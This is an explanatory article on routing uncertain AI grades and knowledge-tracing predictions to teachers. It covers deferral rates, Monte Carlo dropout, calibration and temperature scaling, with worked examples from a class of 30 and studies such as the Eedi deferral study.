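# Routing uncertain AI predictions to teachers: review queues, fallback diagnostics and workload

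## What it means to route a prediction to a teacher

Schools use artificial intelligence (AI) to grade written answers, estimate what a student knows and choose the next question a student sees. Each of these outputs is a prediction, and some are wrong. Routing determines whether each prediction takes effect, goes to a teacher or triggers a fallback diagnostic, which is a further question or short quiz for the student. The choice usually depends on a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. Machine-learning researchers have studied the general idea since roughly the late 1950s, under names such as "selective prediction" and "the reject option", but its application to teachers and students is much more recent.

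### Three kinds of prediction

The easiest prediction to picture is a grade for a short written answer. *Balancing Cost and Quality* (Funayama, Sato and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from a biology test. The question asks for four major steps in protein synthesis, starting with mRNA leaving the cell nucleus. The student writes that the mRNA leaves the nucleus and travels to the ribosome, that the ribosome attaches to it, and that tRNA then attaches codons to the anti-codons. The rubric allows one point for one or two key elements, and the answer earns one point. A grading model computes a probability for each possible score from the same text. The most probable score is the predicted grade, which a teacher can check by reading the answer.

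Nobody can observe a student's knowledge directly, so knowledge tracing predicts whether the student will answer the next question correctly, given their earlier answers. *Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Eedi, a mathematics platform where students take five-question quizzes that get harder as they go. Its models take in up to 100 earlier answers, about 20 quizzes' worth, and output the probability that the next answer will be correct. Suppose a model outputs 0.55 for a student on a question about adding fractions. When she answers it a minute later, the prediction can be compared with the result.

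A recommender, the component that ranks candidate questions, might use that estimate of 0.55 to choose a fractions question of middling difficulty for her next, rather than an easy one. Her answer can't establish whether this was the right choice, because it shows only whether she could do the question she got, not whether a different one would have taught her more.

When the system defers a grade to a teacher, the teacher supplies the right one. A teacher who receives a deferred estimate of a student's knowledge rarely has a better probability to enter, and it is more useful to talk to the student, look at her working or set a different exercise.

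### The definition, and a class of 30

Routing has four parts: a system that makes predictions, a set of cases, a rule that splits the cases, and a receiver for the cases the rule holds back.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) formalizes every part of routing except the recipient. It pairs a predictor $f$ with a selection function $g$, which outputs 1 or 0 for each case $x$. The program returns the prediction $f(x)$ if $g(x)=1$ and "don't know" if $g(x)=0$.

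For a program that sorts photographs, "don't know" can be the end of the matter. A student who has handed in an answer still needs a grade. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore add a decision-maker who takes over the withheld cases. Write $s=1$ for a deferred case and $s=0$ for the rest, and the output of the whole arrangement is

$$\hat{Y} = (1-s)\,\hat{Y}_M + s\,\hat{Y}_D$$

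where $\hat{Y}_M$ is the model's prediction and $\hat{Y}_D$ the decision-maker's. The receiver's mistakes count in this sum just as the model's do. In a school the receiver is usually the teacher, but a fallback diagnostic can fill the role too, since the student's reply to an extra question supplies some of the missing information.

An arrangement counts as routing only if the predictions that the rule keeps take effect without anyone's approval and the predictions it defers have no effect until the receiver has dealt with the case.

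In a class of 30 students, each student hands in 5 short answers. An AI system predicts a grade for each of the 150 answers and gives each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1, often the probability of the chosen grade. The school sets a threshold of 0.70, and the system defers every grade with a lower confidence to a teacher. If 30 grades fall below the threshold, the deferral rate is 30 out of 150, or 20%. Coverage, the share of predictions that take effect without review, is 120 out of 150, or 80%.

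*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how an answer moves through such a system. The model predicts a grade of 3 out of 5 with 40% confidence, and a teacher reviews the answer and changes the grade to 4. The system then retrains on the correction. For a similar answer, the model now predicts 4 out of 5 with 80% confidence, and the system accepts that grade automatically. A confidence threshold of 0.70 would also send the first answer to a teacher and let the second through.

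A school can fix the threshold or the deferral rate, but not both. Funayama and colleagues fix the threshold. They use answers that humans have already graded to choose one that keeps the errors left after human regrading within a limit. Mitton and colleagues fix the rate by deferring the most uncertain fifth of predictions. With a threshold of 0.70, a harder assignment next week might send the teacher 55 answers instead of 30, whereas with a rate of 20% the teacher always gets 30, however well or badly the model has done.

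Coverage does not measure correctness. Suppose 18 of the 150 AI grades are wrong, 12 among the deferred answers and 6 among those kept. The error rate on the kept grades, which Geifman and El-Yaniv call selective risk, is 6 out of 120, or 5%. If the teacher then grades all 30 deferred answers correctly, 6 of the class's 150 grades are still wrong, or 4%, compared with 12% without the teacher. Raising the threshold would normally lower the error rate on kept grades but give the teacher more answers to grade. On a standard set of small photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv's method kept about 96% of cases with an error rate near 5%, or about 79% with an error rate just under 1%.

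The 20% in the example is a convenient figure and may be optimistic for grading. Raikote and colleagues' system automatically graded between 35% and 65% of answers at what they count as expert quality, a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80 (a measure of agreement with human grades on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). For the class of 30, that would leave the teacher with roughly 50 to 100 answers. In *Learning When to Defer to Humans for Short Answer Grading*, Li, Zhang and colleagues used a weaker model, which graded middle-school physics answers with about 62% accuracy. They had to defer 65% of the answers to reach the 93% accuracy of expert human coders, which would be equivalent to deferring 98 of the class's 150 answers.

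Deferred answers are spread unevenly across questions. One of the rules that Li and colleagues tried deferred 27% of answers overall, most heavily on two of the nine questions. A teacher with 30 answers to review might find that 20 of them are for the same question.

### Full automation, full review, audits and alerts

The table compares these arrangements by showing what would happen to the 150 answers by Friday if the teacher fell ill on Monday and did no work all week. It also shows what the teacher would otherwise have done.

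| Arrangement | AI grades in effect by Friday | The teacher's part when present |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 150 | None |
| Random audit of 20% | 150 | Checks a random 30 |
| Routing with 20% deferral | 120 | Decides the 30 with the lowest confidence |
| Alert | 0 | Decides all 150, with a warning on some |
| Full review | 0 | Approves, edits or rejects all 150 |

*Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper from Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, repeats that Ofqual's rules do not allow a mark to be decided by AI alone. In a blog post on the same day, Ofqual (2026) explained that marking decisions require human-based judgement. A later policy update left that approach unchanged, according to the notice reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. It is less clear whether routing would comply, because in the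 class of 30, a student whose five answers all clear the threshold gets every mark from software alone. The regulation applies to formal qualifications, however, not to a weekly quiz.

Singapore's education ministry uses full review for Markly, a tool that drafts feedback on essays. Tushara (2026) reports in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* that teachers review, edit or reject the tool's suggestions before students receive any feedback. An English teacher in the pilot said that six rounds of drafts took three weeks with the tool and would have taken almost a whole term to mark by hand. That is one teacher's estimate, but it means routing has to save time compared with reviewing every AI draft, not only compared with grading by hand.

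*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes a system close to the border between full review and routing. A large language model proposes scores, the system flags uncertain or inconsistent cases, and the instructor remains responsible for every final grade. This is formally full review, but it becomes routing in practice if the instructor reads the flagged answers closely and accepts the others with little checking. In that case, the instructor's habits, rather than a set rule, determine which scores get a close review.

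A random audit selects cases regardless of confidence, so it can find wrong grades that routing misses because their high confidence keeps them from reaching the teacher. Li and colleagues suggest re-coding random samples after their system has graded a full dataset, to check quality. Auditing only one class would be a weak check. If 6 of the 120 kept grades are wrong and the teacher rechecks a random 12, there is a slightly better than even chance of finding none of the 6. Estimating an error rate with any precision requires pooling audits from many classes.

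An alert gives the teacher information but leaves the whole decision to the teacher. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, contrast models that help a human decide, such as risk scores in intensive care, with models that make the final prediction on a selected subset of cases. According to *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026), automated scores in schools also commonly support human graders, helping them detect and correct possible errors.

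### Four hard cases

Suppose a dashboard colours a student's name red when a knowledge-tracing model's prediction about her is uncertain. The software still picks her next question as it does for everyone else, and the teacher may or may not walk over. This is an alert added to full automation. It would become routing if the software also stopped picking her questions until the teacher had acted.

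An "ask my teacher" button can serve as a routing rule if pressing it holds back the student's grade until the teacher has reviewed it. The definition doesn't require the rule to use the model's confidence. If the student has already received the grade and it stands during the review, pressing the button is an appeal. Appeals can expose high-confidence mistakes that no confidence threshold would catch, although few students are likely to contest a grade that is too generous.

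If AI grades stand after 48 hours unless a teacher changes them, and nobody opens the queue, routing turns into full automation with a delay. The last grades to take effect are the 30 deferred ones, in which the system had the least confidence. The settings page may still show a 20% deferral rate, although the AI decided every grade and true coverage is 100%. For any system with a time limit, the figure to ask for is the share of deferred cases that a teacher decided.

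If a system defers every case, its coverage is zero. This is full review if the teacher sees the proposed grades, and ordinary hand grading if not. The error rate on kept grades is undefined because it would be zero errors divided by zero grades. A school could cause this by accident if it set a threshold so strict that no prediction met it.

### Two hopes and two doubts

Routing uncertain predictions to teachers is meant to let through fewer harmful errors than full automation while requiring less work from teachers than full review. Funayama and colleagues combine these aims in one goal, to minimise the cost of human grading while guaranteeing its quality. The idea has had some use outside research papers. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* mentions a project that automatically referred lower-confidence responses for human review, and says this let examiners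 concentrate on the answers where their expertise added most. The association, whose members include technology providers, does not name the project.

Teachers may not catch the errors that reach them, though much of the research assumes they do. In their framework, Funayama and colleagues assume that trained graders make no mistakes, and Li and colleagues simulated the human by looking up the correct label whenever their rule deferred. Under that assumption, the teacher in the class of 30 corrects all 12 wrong grades in the queue, and the class ends up with 6 wrong grades. A teacher with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, might correct only half of the 12, leaving the class with 12 wrong grades in total. Madras and colleagues warn that the person who receives the deferred predictions may also be biased or inconsistent.

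Routing may also save teachers less work than it appears to. Thirty answers are fewer than 150, but they may well be the vague and half-right ones that take longest to grade, and the teacher sees them without the run of similar answers that makes grading quick. Someone also has to open the queue, keep up with it and explain to students why some of them are still waiting. Mitton and colleagues state that their gains are in predictive accuracy and that they did not measure student learning or the mental load on teachers. Li and colleagues left the question of whether the method could work in a classroom to future research.

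## Uncertainty in predictions of what a student knows

Knowledge tracing turns a student's record of answers into a probability that she will get the next question right. If $q_k$ is her $k$-th question and $r_k$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model estimates

$$\hat p_{t+1} = P\big(r_{t+1}=1 \mid (q_1,r_1),\dots,(q_t,r_t),\,q_{t+1}\big)$$

Researchers usually measure accuracy by counting any probability above 0.5 as a prediction of success. This treats 0.55 and 0.95 as the same prediction, equally wrong if the student answers incorrectly, although routing depends on the difference between them.

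Mitton and colleagues tested deferral on three such models. Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT) reads the answers in order and updates a running summary of the student after each one. Self-Attentive Knowledge Tracing (SAKT) uses the whole record at once and gives more weight to the earlier answers most relevant to the next question. Attentive Knowledge Tracing (AKT) also weights earlier answers. It gives more weight to answers whose questions are similar to the next one, and less to older answers to account for forgetting.

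### Two students at 50%

Owen has answered 80 questions on fractions and got about half of them right, in no discernible pattern. The model predicts a 50% chance that he will get the next one right. Another 80 answers probably wouldn't change that figure much, because the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance events such as lucky guesses and arithmetic slips.

Ruth got five hard geometry questions right and five easy fractions questions wrong, and no student in the training data has a record like hers. The model also gives her 50%, but only because it has so little relevant data. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a few more answers from her, or more students like her in the training data, could move the prediction to 20% or 90%.

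A student who gets half the questions right can still be predictable. In *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated two sets of answers, both about 49% correct. In one, every answer was a coin flip. In the other, each answer repeated the previous one with 95% probability, which produced long runs of right and wrong answers. A simple statistical predictor working from past answers was right 50% of the time on the coin flips and 94.5% on the runs.

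Jiang and colleagues also write the average error of any knowledge-tracing model as a sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 \hat P(r)\big]}_{\text{log loss}} = \underbrace{H(r)}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\big]}_{\text{epistemic gap}}$$

Log loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what happened. $H$ is entropy, here the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model with the same inputs. The last term measures how far the model's probabilities $\hat P$ are from the true ones $P$. Nobody can observe the true probabilities in classroom data, so researchers can only estimate how much of the loss comes from each term.

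A model with more inputs can sometimes predict answers that otherwise look random. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) tested models on records from ASSISTments, an online maths platform. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A tree-based model given only the identifiers and earlier results scored 0.697, about the same as the neural networks. With earlier response times, gaps between answers and similar signals as well, it scored 0.771. Owen's seemingly random answers might also be more predictable if the model had data showing when he was rushing.

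Christie, Cook and Rafferty point out in *Uncertainty-preserving deep knowledge tracing with state-space models* that deep knowledge tracing does not measure epistemic uncertainty on its own. Traditional test models do compute a measurement error, but they treat each test separately from the student's earlier answers.

### Monte Carlo dropout, step by step

Engineers often train neural networks with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that it doesn't fit the training data too closely. They normally turn dropout off for real predictions, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The system runs the same student and question through the network many times, with a different random part switched off on each pass, and gets a slightly different probability each time. Given the probabilities $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(M)}$ from $M$ passes, the calculation has four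 steps.

1. Average the passes to get the prediction, $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}$.

2. Compute the variance, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p^{(m)}-\bar p)^2$, or its square root, the standard deviation. This measures how widely the passes spread.

3. Compute the entropy of the average, $H(\bar p) = -\bar p\log_2 \bar p-(1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$. This total entropy is 1 bit when $\bar p$ is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as the prediction nears certainty.

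4. Compute the entropy of each pass separately, average those values, and subtract the result from the total:

$$\text{BALD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

The average entropy estimates the aleatoric part because it measures the uncertainty within each pass. The remainder, called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), estimates the epistemic part because it is large only when the passes disagree.

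Here are invented results for five passes on Owen, Ruth and a third student, Grace, who nearly always gets this kind of question right.

| Student | Five passes | Mean | Standard deviation | Total entropy | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ruth | 0.10, 0.90, 0.30, 0.75, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
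| Grace | 0.93, 0.95, 0.94, 0.96, 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

A system that defers on total entropy treats Owen and Ruth alike, while one that defers on variance or BALD picks out Ruth and ranks Owen with Grace. Owen's passes agree almost perfectly, yet his entropy is as high as it can be, which contradicts the statement in Mitton and colleagues' plain-language account of the study that high entropy means the passes disagree. The system could learn a good deal by asking Ruth an extra question, but it may learn little from asking Owen, who may be as likely to get it right as wrong.

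Mitton and colleagues caution that the formula doesn't always separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty cleanly, and that dropout gives unstable estimates of both. The spread of the predictions also depends on the dropout rate, which is the share of the network that engineers switch off. In the Eedi study, this rate was 50% for SAKT and 20% for the other two models, so a wider spread in one model doesn't necessarily mean that it has learned less.

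Agreement between passes does not prove that a prediction is right. In an extreme example from a different kind of model, *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025, could estimate a learner's chance of getting the next step of a problem right. The model's estimates were fairly consistent from run to run, with correlations of about 0.77, but they were too high by 33 to 47 percentage points on average and barely tracked which steps learners got right.

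### The Eedi study

Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues first applied Monte Carlo dropout to Eedi's data in *Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Tracing Models* (September 2025), where four models predicted which of four answer options a student would choose. The current version, *Knowing When to Defer*, appeared in workshop proceedings in June 2026. It drops one of the models and predicts only whether the student will answer correctly. Three of the four authors work at Eedi, and one of them also co-edited the proceedings.

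The data cover 4,257 multiple-choice questions. The researchers selected students with at least 100 answers and kept the last 100 from each. They trained the models on 11,994 students and tested them on 1,493 other students. The models predicted each answer using only the answers before it, with 100 dropout passes per prediction.

When no predictions were deferred, the three models were almost equally accurate, at 72.2% to 72.4%. Other models have had roughly the same accuracy on similar data. Jiang and colleagues compared 15 knowledge-tracing models on answers that Eedi released for a 2020 competition, and found accuracies from 68% to 73%.

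Deferring the most uncertain 20% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the model. AUC rose by 1.9 to 2.4 points, and F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 1.4 to 4.3. The deferred predictions were wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as the kept ones. To check whether the system was simply deferring hard questions, Mitton and colleagues repeated the comparison within each quarter of the questions by difficulty. The deferred predictions were wrong more often in every quarter, and 2.3 to 2.5 times as often in the hardest one.

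They also asked whether a cheaper method would do as well. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that testing organisations have long used to put students and questions on a common scale. The version in the study gives each student $u$ an ability $\theta_u$, and each question $q$ a difficulty $b_q$ and a discrimination $a_q$, which sets how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker students:

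$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_q(\theta_u-b_q)}}$$

In item response theory (IRT), a student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 0.5 probability of answering correctly, and the prediction is at its most uncertain. Deferring the 20% of predictions that were most uncertain under IRT raised AUC by 0.41 to 0.46 points. Deferring predictions by their variance across dropout passes raised it by 2.0 to 2.4 points, about five times as much.

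Mitton and colleagues examined what the dropout signal contains by regressing the BALD scores of about 110,000 predictions per model on the question's difficulty, the student's ability, the entropy of the IRT prediction, and whether the student had recently met the same subject, topic, subtopic or specific skill. A linear regression explained 1.1% to 3.8% of the variation in the scores. A random forest, which is more flexible and can capture interactions between features, explained 9.8% to 23.2%. The researchers conclude that the remaining 77% to 90% of the signal is information found only in the network.

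That conclusion is stronger than the regression supports. Variation that the features don't explain could be useful information about the student, or it could be noise from the random passes or from one particular training run. The deferral results are better evidence that the signal is useful, because they test it against actual errors. The system also uses total entropy, not BALD, to pick cases for deferral. When Mitton and colleagues repeated the linear regression with total entropy, ordinary features left 60% to 64% of the variation unexplained.

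### What a gain of three points amounts to

The improvement of 2.3 to 3.0 points applies only to the predictions that the system keeps. Deferral produces it by removing some of the worse predictions from the count, without making any prediction better.

The rest of this calculation is arithmetic from the published figures, not a result that Mitton and colleagues report. Take a baseline error rate of 28%. If $k$ is the error rate on kept predictions and deferred predictions are wrong $r$ times as often, then $0.8k + 0.2rk = 0.28$, which gives

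$$k = \frac{0.28}{0.8+0.2r}$$

| | $r = 1.45$ | $r = 1.60$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on kept predictions | 25.7% | 25.0% |
| Error rate on deferred predictions | 37.2% | 40.0% |
| Share of all errors that deferral catches | 26.6% | 28.6% |

Deferring 20% of predictions caught 27% to 29% of all errors, whereas deferring the same share at random would have caught 20%. About a quarter of the predictions that were kept were still wrong. Over 60% of the deferred predictions were correct.

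In a class of 30 where everyone takes a five-question quiz, the model makes 150 predictions and gets about 42 wrong. The system defers 30 predictions to the teacher, of which 11 or 12 are wrong. A random 30 would include about 8 wrong ones, so using the uncertainty signal sends the teacher three or four more errors per quiz for the same number of reviews. The other 30 or 31 errors remain among the predictions that take effect.

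Even the 30 most uncertain predictions from a well-calibrated model should contain about 15 errors at most, because no yes-or-no prediction from such a model should be wrong more than half the time. When it predicts success at 55%, for example, it should be wrong 45% of the time. Finding 11 or 12 errors in 30 cases is therefore a respectable result, and it would be unfair to expect 30. But the limit of 15 is itself low. Many errors in knowledge tracing come from chance in the student's answer, and a teacher who looks at Owen's record can't foresee his next lucky guess either.

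Deferring 20% of predictions may also miss many uncertain ones. Jiang and colleagues found that about 75% of their simple statistical predictor's predictions on the competition data had an entropy of at least 0.8 bits, which corresponds to a probability between roughly 24% and 76%. Adding a neural network improved accuracy in that band by almost 9 points, so some of the uncertainty came from the simple predictor rather than the students. Better models could reduce the number of uncertain predictions, though nobody knows by how much.

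### Which students the system defers

A routing rule could do harm if it deferred predictions about weaker students more often than predictions about stronger ones. Mitton and colleagues divided students into four groups by ability and found deferral rates of 16% to 23%, fairly close to the overall rate of 20%. Rates for female students, male students and those with no recorded gender were between 19% and 22%.

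Age made more difference. The system deferred 15% to 18% of predictions for Years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for Years 9 to 11. Out of 150 predictions, a teacher of a younger class would receive about 23 to 27 cases and a teacher of an older class about 33 to 44. Mitton and colleagues don't regard this as unfair, since older students face harder mathematics, and they note that equal rates would require a separate threshold for each group.

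They attribute the higher rate among older students to harder questions making the models less certain. That explanation fits poorly with their finding that average entropy falls as questions get harder, with a correlation of −0.62. They explain this fall by noting that the models can confidently predict failure on hard questions. Difficulty may still contribute to the age pattern, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

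Confident predictions of failure are a bigger concern. Suppose a model gives a student an 8% chance on a hard question that she would have got right. The entropy is only 0.40 bits, so the system keeps the prediction without showing it to the teacher and may steer her towards easier work. In the 2025 version of the study, entropy was higher on average when students then answered wrongly, which suited the aim of catching misconceptions. In the current version, it is slightly higher when they then answer correctly. Mitton and colleagues say that a perfectly calibrated model would not show such a large reversal, and that the models' confidence about failure needs investigation before anyone uses the method with students.

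This problem can occur even when the system defers to teachers at similar rates across ability groups, because the harm comes from the predictions it doesn't defer.

### How far the result carries

The study used one dataset from one platform, with one kind of question. Zhang, Baker and Basu Mallick (2026), in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, found that accuracy on ASSISTments data varied with question type (multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank or ordering) and with how much practice a student had already had. Confidence estimates may also be less reliable in new settings. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) examined a related task, predicting which university students were at risk. The models overestimated the risk at a second university, even after recalibration, because far fewer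 students there were struggling. A threshold that defers 20% of cases on Eedi could defer a very different share elsewhere.

The Eedi data include only students with at least 100 answers, which leaves a gap for new students. A school would probably most want the system to flag unreliable predictions in the first week of term. *MAML-KT* (Bhattacharjee and Wayllace, 2026) describes earlier findings that standard models, including DKT and SAKT, are much less accurate for unfamiliar students with only a few answers. *UNVaMP* (Cook, Zerouali and colleagues) presents a different knowledge-tracing model, which outputs a range for each student's proficiency along with a best estimate. In simulations, where the researchers knew the true proficiency, both the error and the stated uncertainty shrank as answers accumulated. The uncertainty shrank faster over the first 20 to 30 answers, which suggests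 that the model was overconfident early on. The researchers warn that their uncertainty estimates are not calibrated, and they have yet to check them against accuracy with real students.

Mitton and colleagues trained each model from only one random seed. Their margins of error are narrow, at ±0.13 points for accuracy, but they come from resampling the predictions of the same trained models. A model trained from another seed might produce a different gain or defer different students.

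Two comparisons are also missing. The first is with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the network's raw score by a constant to bring its stated confidence closer to its accuracy. For a right-or-wrong prediction, this changes the confidence figures but not their order, so it would defer the same 20% as the uncorrected network with dropout off. The comparison would therefore show whether 100 passes choose cases better than one pass, which matters to a platform that has to pay for the extra computation. The second is with a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several copies of the same network trained from different random seeds (*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2025). An ensemble takes longer to train, but it would also show how much the choice of seed matters.

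A platform might do better to fix some errors before deferring anything. Yan, Tang and Shimada (2026), in *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing*, found that trained models are often consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic about particular questions. Their method estimates a correction for each question from recent answers and makes it smaller when there are few answers to learn from. Suppose a model gives students a 60% chance on a question that 75% of them get right. With 54 answers, the median in their Eedi data, the correction would move the prediction to about 73%. With only four answers, three of them right, it would move it to about 67%. (These are worked figures from their formula, leaving out a final adjustment that applies to all questions.)

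The correction raised average AUC on Eedi data by 3.9 points across five models without deferring any predictions. That is more than Mitton and colleagues gained by deferring a fifth of predictions, but the results aren't directly comparable. Yan and colleagues tested their models on later answers than those used for training, and their versions of DKT and SAKT started from an AUC of about 72%, compared with 76% to 77% in Mitton and colleagues' study. The stronger versions may already have learned much of what the correction supplies. AKT, which started at 77% in Yan and colleagues' test, got slightly worse with the correction. Still, the correction takes seconds to compute and sends nothing to teachers, so a platform could try it first and then measure how much deferral adds.

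*Uncertainty-aware Knowledge Tracing* (2025) also supports modelling uncertainty. It represents a student's interactions as probability distributions instead of fixed values, and claims better predictions than earlier deep models on six datasets. Those results measure accuracy when the model answers every case, so they don't show whether its uncertainty identifies the right cases to send to a teacher.

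Nobody has yet tried the Eedi method in a classroom. All the results come from past answers, so the next question was already fixed and no teacher saw a deferred case. Mitton and colleagues propose sending uncertain predictions to a teacher's review queue or using them to trigger a fallback diagnostic, and they call a live trial the natural next step.

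## Confidence in automated grades

Unlike a knowledge-tracing model, which is designed to output a probability, a language model that grades an answer outputs text, such as "2 out of 2". A school that wants to send doubtful grades to teachers therefore needs another way to estimate confidence. Developers use the model's internal probabilities, the agreement between repeated runs, or a confidence figure that the model writes next to the grade.

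### Where the confidence comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Where the grade belongs, it might give 87% to "2", 12% to "1" and nearly all the rest to "0", so the confidence is 87%. This takes only one run of the model, but the developer needs access to the probabilities. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) left such measures out of a large comparison, partly because users of commercial models often can't see them.

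Token probability is of little use to a school when the model's earlier text has already settled the grade. If the model has just written "the student therefore earns both points", the next number will almost certainly be 2, whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, by Cong, Hahn and colleagues, explains its own weak results with token probability in a similar way, arguing that the measure mostly reflects how firmly the model has committed to a grade.

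The system measures agreement by grading the same answer several times with some randomness. If four of five runs give a 2, the confidence is 80%. This works with any model, but five runs take five times as much computation, and the method fails when every run makes the same mistake. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) explains that, for language models that judge answers, averaging over runs reduces random error but not systematic error.

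Stated confidence is the easiest of the three to obtain. The prompt asks for a grade and a confidence number, say from 1 to 10, and the model returns both in one run. But the model generates the number as it does any other text, and nothing ties it to how often the model is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests outside grading in which stated confidence was close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, while uncertainty computed from token probabilities did substantially better.

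### Calibration and temperature scaling

A grader is calibrated if 80% of the grades it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far it falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the grades into $B$ bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

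$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose 100 of a class's 150 grades have an average confidence of 95%, and 85 of them are right. The other 50 have an average confidence of 65%, and 30 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of grades in each group, gives an ECE of about 0.083. Raikote and colleagues treat anything below 0.1 as acceptable.

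To decide which answers to send to teachers, a school needs a confidence measure that separates right grades from wrong ones. A low ECE doesn't guarantee this. If a grader is right 75% of the time and attaches 75% confidence to every grade, its ECE is zero, but the school can't use that confidence to choose which answers to defer. One way to measure the separation is AUC, which compares the confidence of right and wrong grades in pairs.

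Temperature scaling corrects calibration by dividing all of the model's raw scores by one number, $T$. If $z_g$ is the score for grade $g$, the scaled probability is

$$P(g;T)=\frac{e^{z_g/T}}{\sum_{h} e^{z_h/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible grades $h$. Developers try many values of $T$ on answers that humans have already graded, and keep the one with the lowest ECE. Here is an invented answer with three possible grades.

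| Grade | Raw score | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% |

The model picks a 2 in both columns because dividing every score by the same positive number can't change their order. Scaling changes only the confidence, which falls from 87% to 67%. With a threshold of 70%, the system would accept this grade before scaling and defer it afterwards. Scaling would make much less difference to a school that always defers the least certain 20%. With three or more possible grades, however, it can reverse the confidence ranking of two answers that were close, for example when one has a single plausible alternative grade and the other has two.

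The best $T$ varies from course to course. Raikote and colleagues found it to be 1.82 for engineering answers, where the model had been overconfident, 1.17 for elementary science and 0.34 for data-mining exams. A value below 1 raises confidence, so the model had been underconfident on the data-mining exams, although they generally describe such models as heavily overconfident. ECE fell from 0.270 to 0.094 on the data-mining exams and from 0.097 to 0.046 on the engineering answers, but only from 0.089 to 0.084 on elementary science. Because $T$ is a single number, it can't raise confidence on one question while lowering it on another.

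### Which measure finds the wrong grades

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared all three measures on seven open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models decided whether an answer met a rubric item. The more than 22,000 answers came from RiceChem (long chemistry answers), SciEntsBank (elementary-school science) and Beetle (electronics). On average, the models were right about three-quarters of the time.

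| Measure | ECE, all models | AUC, three smaller models | AUC, four larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.166 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.229 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

(The AUC figures are simple averages of the published results for the three datasets.)

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend stated confidence because it had the lowest ECE. This is a weaker reason to use it for routing than it seems, because they compared raw confidences. A correction such as temperature scaling can lower a high ECE but does little for a measure that can't separate right grades from wrong ones. Stated confidence and token probability were nearly equal at separating them in the larger models, with token probability slightly ahead on two of the three datasets. Neither did it well, since an AUC of 0.64 means that if each right grade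 is paired with each wrong one, the wrong grade had the higher confidence in more than a third of the pairs.

Agreement did badly because all five runs gave the same verdict 89.5% of the time. In a class with 150 grades, about 16 would have split votes to alert the teacher to possible errors. If a quarter of the grades (about 38) were wrong, at least 20 of those errors would have unanimous votes.

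The other two measures also clustered near the top of the scale, with 86% of confidences above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would defer almost no answers. To keep the error rate on accepted grades at 5%, however, the largest model could accept only 11.5% of SciEntsBank answers, and the best result for any model was 19.5%. At those rates, the models would accept 17 to 29 of the class's 150 answers.

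Cong and colleagues got a different order. They used one model, gpt-oss-20b, on 4,562 SciEntsBank answers and set aside a tenth of them to recalibrate each measure with Platt scaling, which works like temperature scaling but can also shift all the scores up or down. After recalibration, agreement had the lowest ECE (0.029), followed by stated confidence (0.051) and token probability (0.096). Token probability was also the worst of the three at separating right grades from wrong ones.

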